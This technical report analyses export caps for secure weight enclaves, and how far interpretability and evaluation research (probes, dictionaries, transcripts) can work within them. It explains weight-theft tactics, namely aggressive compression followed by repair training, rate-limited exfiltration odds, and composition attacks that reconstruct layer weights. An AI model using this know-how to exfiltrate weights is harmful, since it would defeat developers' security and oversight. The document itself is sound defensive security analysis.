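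Under a percentage cap, the number of tokens whose activations researchers can export grows with model size, but more slowly than the amount of text they can export. If a dense model's width and depth increase in proportion, its parameter count grows with the cube of its width, while the number of tokens researchers can record at every layer grows only in proportion to the width. Llama 3.1 405B has 15 times as many parameters as Gemma 3 27B, so the cap allows 15 times as much text but only 2.4 times as many tokens recorded at every layer.

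Some important private models may be fairly small. In a later comment on his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt wrote that a trend towards smaller models had made upload limits look somewhat less compelling. He guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a 1% cap on such a model would be 2 GB, half of what 1,000 transcripts need. He added that developers don't usually need to send users the model's reasoning, which reduces the outgoing data considerably. That reduction wouldn't apply to evaluators who want to read the reasoning. Another commenter expected models to start growing again in 2026, and the largest open-weight models have done so.

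A developer could guarantee researchers a minimum export budget in bytes, but a minimum large enough to be useful might allow too large a share of a small model's weights to be exported. A 10 GB minimum would equal 1% of Kimi K2's weights and 19% of Gemma 3 27B's.

### Caps based on compressed weights

All the percentages so far are relative to the weights' normal stored size. If a developer bases the cap on the smallest compressed copy that still works, every research allowance shrinks in proportion.

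That copy may be very small. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary compression must leave a model fast enough to use, while a thief can spend time and money repairing the model after the theft. The paper's method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a learned list of patterns. It then compresses the remaining error in the same way, up to four times. The thief rebuilds the weights and trains the model further to recover what the compression lost.

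One paper reports compressing Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, to 1.15 bits per parameter. After further training on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data, its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen by only 1.6%. A model that started from random weights and received the same training scored no better than chance, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed weights. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

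The evidence for stronger compression is more indirect. Brown and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 70B might compress to 0.1 bits per parameter, because its rebuilt weights stayed numerically close to the originals. That doesn't show that the rebuilt model would answer questions well. The table applies both rates, and the 4-bit format that developers already use for some models, to Llama 3.1 405B, which Brown and colleagues didn't test.

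| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | 1% cap | Tokens at all layers | Tokens at one layer | 4 MB transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 810 GB | 8.1 GB | 1,960 | 247,000 | 2,025 |
| 4 | 203 GB | 2.0 GB | 490 | 61,800 | 506 |
| 1.15 | 58 GB | 582 MB | 141 | 17,800 | 145 |
| 0.1 | 5.1 GB | 51 MB | 12 | 1,540 | 12 |

At 1.15 bits, researchers could still take out papers, probes and the 5,000 activations needed to train a probe. A dictionary of 16,384 features, which takes up 1.07 GB, would no longer fit in the budget. At 0.1 bits, even the probe's training data would be too large.

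Researchers can compress their exports too, but they can't compress activations as much as a thief can compress stolen weights. This is because a thief can repair a damaged model by training it, while researchers have no comparable way to restore detail lost from a recording. Text compresses better than activations. If a language model shrank the transcripts to a tenth of their size, a ratio Rinberg and colleagues cite for Wikipedia articles, the 145 transcripts allowed at 1.15 bits would become about 1,450.

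### The same exports under a daily rate

Under a rate cap, an export that is too large for a total cap can still leave if the researcher waits long enough. The 40 million activations from one layer of Llama 3.1 405B take up 1.31 TB. At 100 GB a day, the rate in Rinberg's example, exporting them takes

1,310 GB / 100 GB per day = 13.1 days

At the same rate, the weights could leave in 8.1 days. The export takes 162% as long because it is 162% of the model's size. The percentages in the first table can therefore be read as times as well:

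time to export = share of model size × time to copy the model

If a developer lowered the export rate so that copying Llama's weights took a year, exporting the activations would take 591 days. One dictionary of 262,144 features would take about eight days, and 1,000 transcripts would take just under two days.

Compression makes it harder to choose a safe rate. Brown and colleagues model a theft in which the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing each day. The chance that the thief finishes unnoticed after T days is

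(1 − p)^T

At 100 GB a day, a thief would need 8.1 days to copy Llama's full 810 GB and, with a 10% daily chance of detection, would escape notice 43% of the time. A 58 GB copy would take only 14 hours, and the thief would succeed 94% of the time. To make the smaller copy also take 8.1 days, the developer would have to reduce the rate to about 7.2 GB a day. Exporting the 40 million activations at that rate would take six months.

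A fixed daily limit is more convenient than a cap set as a percentage of model size for researchers working on small models, but it protects those models poorly. At 100 GB a day, exporting the 40 million activations from Gemma 3 27B would take 4.3 days, while the whole model could be copied out in 13 hours.

### When are the necessary outputs much smaller than the model?

The draft SL5 standard relies on protected models being much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify how much larger. If the model has to be at least ten times the size of the outputs, the assumption amounts to a cap of 10% of the model's size.

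On that reading, the claim holds for nearly all evaluation work on large models. The main exceptions are full output probabilities, logs that repeat the same text, and large collections of screenshots. The draft suggests removing the model's reasoning from its responses before they leave as one way to save bandwidth. Evaluators often need that reasoning to judge a model's behaviour, and including it adds little data relative to the size of a large model. The 1,000 transcripts of a million tokens each amount to less than 0.5% of the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

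In interpretability, probes, their training data and small recordings fit under the cap. Dictionaries covering a few layers also fit if the model is large. Recordings used to train dictionaries are too large, as are full sets of dictionaries for dense models. The draft keeps such work inside the enclave, so the size of these files matters only when researchers need to take them out.

The assumption also covers all exports from an enclave, whichever team makes them. If twenty teams each took 1,000 transcripts from Llama 3.1 405B, they would export 80 GB in total, or 9.9% of the model's size. If each team also took one dictionary of 262,144 features, the total would rise to 424 GB, more than half the size of the weights.

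## Can the heavy work be done inside, with only results exported?

For studies that use probes, it usually can. Suppose researchers want to train a probe that detects deception, using 10,000 transcripts of 500 tokens each and one layer of Llama 3.1 405B. If they take the activations out and train the probe on their own machines, they export

10,000 × 500 × 16,384 × 2 bytes = 164 GB

This is a fifth of the model's size, so it exceeds even the 10% cap. If they train the probe inside the weight enclave, they export the probe and one four-byte score per transcript:

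32.8 KB + 10,000 × 4 bytes = 73 KB

The second export is about two million times smaller, and the probe is the same. The researchers could train a probe on each of the 126 layers and export all the probes and scores in 9.2 MB. Exporting the activations from every layer instead would take 20.6 TB, about 25 times the size of the model.

But a team that has only the probe would have to go back to the enclave to train one for another property, while a team that has the recording would not.

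### How remote execution works

Researchers already work this way on open-weight models that are too large for their own computers. The US National Science Foundation funds a shared service for them, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which they use through a free software library called NNsight. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe how an experiment runs:

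1. The researcher writes the experiment on their own computer, without the model's weights. NNsight turns it into a graph, which lists the operations to perform and the points in the model where each one reads or changes an activation.
2. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, which already has the model loaded.
3. The server runs the model and performs each operation when the calculation reaches the right point.
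4. The server returns the values that the researcher marked for saving and discards the rest.

The size of the export depends on what the researcher saves. In an example by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, setting three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to a high value makes the model continue "The truth is the" with "lie". Their code saves the model's full output, then picks out the most likely word on the researcher's computer. The full output contains 128,000 scores for each token of the prompt, which take up at least 1 MB. If the server picked the word, it would return only an 8-byte token number.

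A researcher can also group several runs into one session and pass activations between them on the server. In an example from the NNsight guide, the first run uses a sentence about the sport that the footballer Megan Rapinoe plays. The server copies one activation from that run into a run about the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal, to test whether this changes the sport the model names. On Llama 3.1 405B, the copied activation would take up 32.8 KB, but it stays on the server. The researcher receives two token IDs, one from the changed run and one from an unchanged run for comparison.

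Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, which sends activations to the researcher's computer to be changed and sent back. Over a connection of about 60 MB per second, the two were about equally fast when both returned the model's final activations. When the experiment changed activations partway through, NDIF was much faster because it did the work on the server and returned only a summary measure. Keeping activations on the server can therefore speed up this kind of experiment, even when nobody is guarding the weights.

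Recording activations also slows a model down only modestly. The tool that Pour Demain used in its enclave trial made text generation about 20% slower in a test on a 30-billion-parameter model. On the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, the same tool ran three lie-detection probes on 371 dialogues in about four and a half minutes, using 16 processors.

### Limits and usage

In their main text, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set no limit on how much data a researcher may save. NDIF hosts models that anyone can download, so it does not need to protect their weights.

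Globus Compute, a service that runs research code on remote machines, limits each function's result to 10 MB, according to Globus, and larger results are lost. A 10 MB result can hold 305 activations from one layer of Llama 3.1 405B. Globus recommends a separate file-transfer service for larger results, which suggests that the limit is meant to keep messages small. Because the limit applies to each result separately, 81,000 results could together carry all 810 GB of Llama's weights. A weight enclave would need to limit the total across all requests.

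The enclave's operator would also have to count everything returned to the researcher besides the saved values. For example, when NNsight runs an experiment remotely, anything the code prints goes back to the researcher as a log message.

Usage figures are sparse. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists more than 100 universities and labs and more than 1,000 research citations, and the service offers Llama 3.1 405B. These figures suggest that remote execution is useful to many researchers, but they don't show how many bytes a typical experiment returns, which a developer would need to know to set a cap.

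### Does remote execution protect the weights?

NDIF blocks direct access to the model's parameters and allows only operations on an approved list, mainly to stop researchers who share a model from interfering with one another. A private model needs stronger protection, because someone who can save enough inputs and outputs of a linear layer can work out the layer's weights without reading them.

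An attacker can also combine individually authorised operations to get data out. Thiergart and colleagues call these "composition attacks" and write that current processors lack mechanisms to prevent them. One remedy they consider promising is to allow only larger, pre-built blocks of operations that reviewers have checked both separately and together. This would make the service safer but less flexible.

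NNsight has become more flexible since Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described it. According to the guide, since version 0.5 it has compiled the researcher's own Python code and run it alongside the model. This lets researchers use ordinary conditions and loops, but a reviewer has to check a program rather than a list of known operations. The older design, with a hard limit on returned bytes, might suit a private enclave better.

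### Ways to shrink what must leave

Some studies need more than a finished probe. The table shows several ways to reduce the 164 GB recording from the worked study. All the savings are calculated.

| What leaves the enclave | Size | Times smaller | Lowest cap that allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations, 16 bits per number | 164 GB | 1 | none |
| All activations, 4 bits per number | 41 GB | 4 | 10% |
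| 32 active features per token | 960 MB | 171 | 1% |
| Summary for refitting linear probes | 537 MB | 305 | 0.1% |
| One average activation per transcript | 328 MB | 500 | 0.1% |
| One probe and its scores | 73 KB | 2.3 million | 0.1% |

**Averaging over tokens** replaces the 500 activations from each transcript with their mean. For a linear probe with learned numbers w, this loses nothing if the transcript's score is the average of its token scores, because

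w · (average of the activations) = average of (w · each activation)

Averaging over all 500 tokens loses the position of whatever the probe detected and weakens brief signals. If deception affects 5 of the 500 tokens, the average shifts by a hundredth as much as each affected token does. Averaging also reduces random variation, but by a factor of at most √500, or about 22, which it reaches if the tokens vary independently. The signal would therefore stand out at most about a fifth as clearly as it does in a single affected token. Separate averages for ten segments of 50 tokens each would preserve more detail and take up 3.3 GB, which fits under a 1% cap.

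**Using fewer bits per number** keeps every token but saves much less. Rounding can also damage the recording. Yeung's remedy for GPT-2 was to rescale each position first, but nobody has shown that this works on a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

**Exporting only active features** requires a dictionary already trained inside the enclave. If 32 features are active for a token, and each needs 4 bytes for its number and 2 for its strength, the export is 192 bytes per token. A full activation from Llama 3.1 8B is 8,192 bytes, about 43 times as large. For Llama 3.1 405B the ratio is about 171, because the activation is four times as large and the list of features is the same length.

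This method loses whatever the dictionary fails to capture. In the formula that Koriagin and colleagues fitted for Llama 3.1 8B, explained variance levels off at 0.76 even with unlimited features and data. About a quarter of the variation in the activations would be missing, and a new or rare property might be in that quarter. The recipient also needs the dictionary's decoder to turn the features back into approximate activations. For 262,144 features on Llama 3.1 405B, the decoder takes up 8.6 GB, just over the 1% cap.

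A less familiar option is to export **a summary of how the numbers in the activations vary together**. A linear probe fitted by least squares depends on the recording only through

XᵀX and Xᵀy

where X is the table of activations, with one row per token, and y is the list of labels. XᵀX holds 134 million different numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, or 537 MB at four bytes each, no matter how many tokens went into it. Each set of labels adds only 66 KB. Outside researchers could then refit the probe with different settings or leave out parts of the activation. They couldn't add new labels later or train a non-linear probe, and they would need a second summary, also 537 MB, to test the probe on separate data.

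These savings don't always multiply. An average of the active features of 500 tokens could include as many as 16,000 different features. At 6 bytes each, they would take up 96 KB, about three times as much as a plain average activation.

### Where the researchers would work

The SL5 draft keeps interpretability work in the weight enclave, where Thiergart and colleagues allow only tested and cryptographically signed code and prohibit interactive coding. Researchers who study activations often write a few lines, look at the result and decide what to try next, which they couldn't do there.

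The protected network around the enclave has looser rules than the enclave itself, and allows code that hasn't had full human review if it runs in a confined environment with few privileges. A team could use approved code to record activations inside the enclave, then move a sample into the protected network and explore it there. Under a 1% cap on Llama 3.1 405B, the sample could contain 247,000 activations, enough for every token of about 490 transcripts in the worked study.

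Greenblatt proposed a similar arrangement for Redwood Research. An inner data centre holds the weights, an intermediate one next to it serves approved researchers, and an outer one communicates with users. He would limit uploads at each boundary, and he argues that for many kinds of research the data never has to leave the local network. He also suggests subsidising outside groups that use the model heavily so that they can work in the intermediate data centre.

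The limit on data moving from the inner zone to the intermediate zone could be looser than the limit on data leaving for the outside world, because data in the intermediate zone must cross a second boundary to get out. At 100 GB a day, the 164 GB recording would reach the researchers in less than two days, and they could later export a 73 KB result. But the same connection could carry the whole model into the intermediate zone in 8.1 days. If the developer relaxes the inner limit that far, the intermediate zone needs protection almost as strong as the enclave's.

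That protection would affect who can work there. In the SL5 draft, every place with access to the network is a hardened area without wireless devices. Only people with the highest internal clearance may enter unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. An outside researcher without that clearance would need a log of everything they did and a continuous escort, which the developer would have to provide for all of a three-month project.

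### Moving large recordings on disks

Thiergart and colleagues require encrypted physical media for transfers above the bandwidth limit. One large hard drive can hold the 5.2 TB of activations that a dictionary for Llama 3.1 405B might need, but it could also hold six copies of the model's weights. Encryption protects the weights from someone who steals the drive in transit, but not from a recipient who has the key, so somebody would still have to verify what the drive contains.

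A smaller disc would restore a firm limit on how much data could leave. A 25 GB disc can't hold more than 3% of Llama's 16-bit weights, whatever an attacker writes on it. The operator would have to count discs as carefully as bytes sent over a cable. The recording from the worked study would need seven discs.

Greenblatt's design is stricter in routine operation, when nothing leaves the data centre except staff, whom guards search and scan on the way out. He allows one exception, for carrying the finished weights from a training site to the site that runs the model. A developer could arrange an equally guarded transfer for an important research recording, but probably not for every project.

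### Costs to research

Probes need a modest amount of **computing power**, and dictionaries need more. Goodfire recorded Kimi K2 Thinking at 14,000 tokens per second on one machine. Llama 3.1 405B uses almost 13 times as many parameters for each token. If speed falls in proportion, recording the 5 million tokens in the worked study would take about 75 minutes on comparable hardware. Recording the 160 million tokens for a large dictionary would take about 40 hours, not counting training the dictionary. Exporting that recording at 100 GB a day would take 52 days, so the work would still finish sooner inside.

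The developer must provide this hardware, and the cost depends on whether researchers can share it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast NDIF with Garçon, Anthropic's internal research system, which lets researchers run any code but gives each a separate copy of the model. A copy of Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits needs at least eleven processors with 80 GB of memory each, so ten researchers would need 110. With restrictions on code like NDIF's, they could share one copy, though they might have to queue.

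Many outside researchers would gain from using the developer's hardware. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 still studied weak models, which scored below 40% on the general-knowledge test MMLU. They suggest this is partly because large models are hard to run.

**Waiting for code approval** could be a greater burden, especially in exploratory work. A project that revises its code 50 times would wait 50 working days if each approval took one day. If each approval took 28 minutes, as the whole process did in OpenMined's trial with GPT-2, the total would be about 23 hours. Neither figure is a good forecast, because the trial was very small and the SL5 control doesn't specify how long testing and signing should take.

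Researchers can avoid some of these delays by testing their code elsewhere first. NNsight can check the shapes of the arrays in an experiment without running the model, which catches many simple mistakes. A team can also develop its method on an open-weight model and submit the code once it works. A developer could also approve a general analysis tool once and then let researchers change its settings, such as the layer, the prompts and the kind of probe. None of this helps much when the private model does something unexpected and researchers need a new kind of analysis.

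Material going into the enclave may also be delayed. Thiergart and colleagues require screening for all outside data, including prompts and evaluation sets, and list jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) among the things to block. A safety evaluator's test set may consist largely of such prompts. The draft provides for human review of material that the automatic screening flags, so a reviewer could let the test set through, but the evaluators would have to plan for the delay.

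Exporting only results hurts reanalysis and replication most. With a probe and its scores, other researchers can recalculate the probe's accuracy, but they can't find out whether it detects deception or something that accompanies deception in these transcripts, such as a change of topic. Masters, Liu and Albrecht's reanalysis of published transcripts is the best evidence that such checks matter. Reanalysing recorded activations may produce similar surprises, but that is an inference from a different kind of data.

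A developer could reduce this loss by keeping the recording inside and letting other teams run their own analyses on it. Storing 164 GB costs little. The original researchers could export a 32-byte cryptographic fingerprint of the recording, so that later teams can check that nobody has changed the recording. Remote execution also makes experiments easier to repeat, because researchers can save an NNsight graph and send it to the server again. Replication would still depend on the developer, who would have to keep the old model available and grant access to people who might criticise the first result.

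Researchers could also export a random sample for an outside team to check. All the activations from 100 of the 10,000 transcripts take up 1.6 GB, or 0.2% of the model's size, which fits under a 1% cap. The outside team could run the exported probe on them and see whether it produces the reported scores. If the probe is right about 90% of the time, a sample of 100 would measure its accuracy to within about six percentage points. That would reveal a serious error in the original analysis, but the sample would usually miss behaviour that occurs once in a thousand transcripts.
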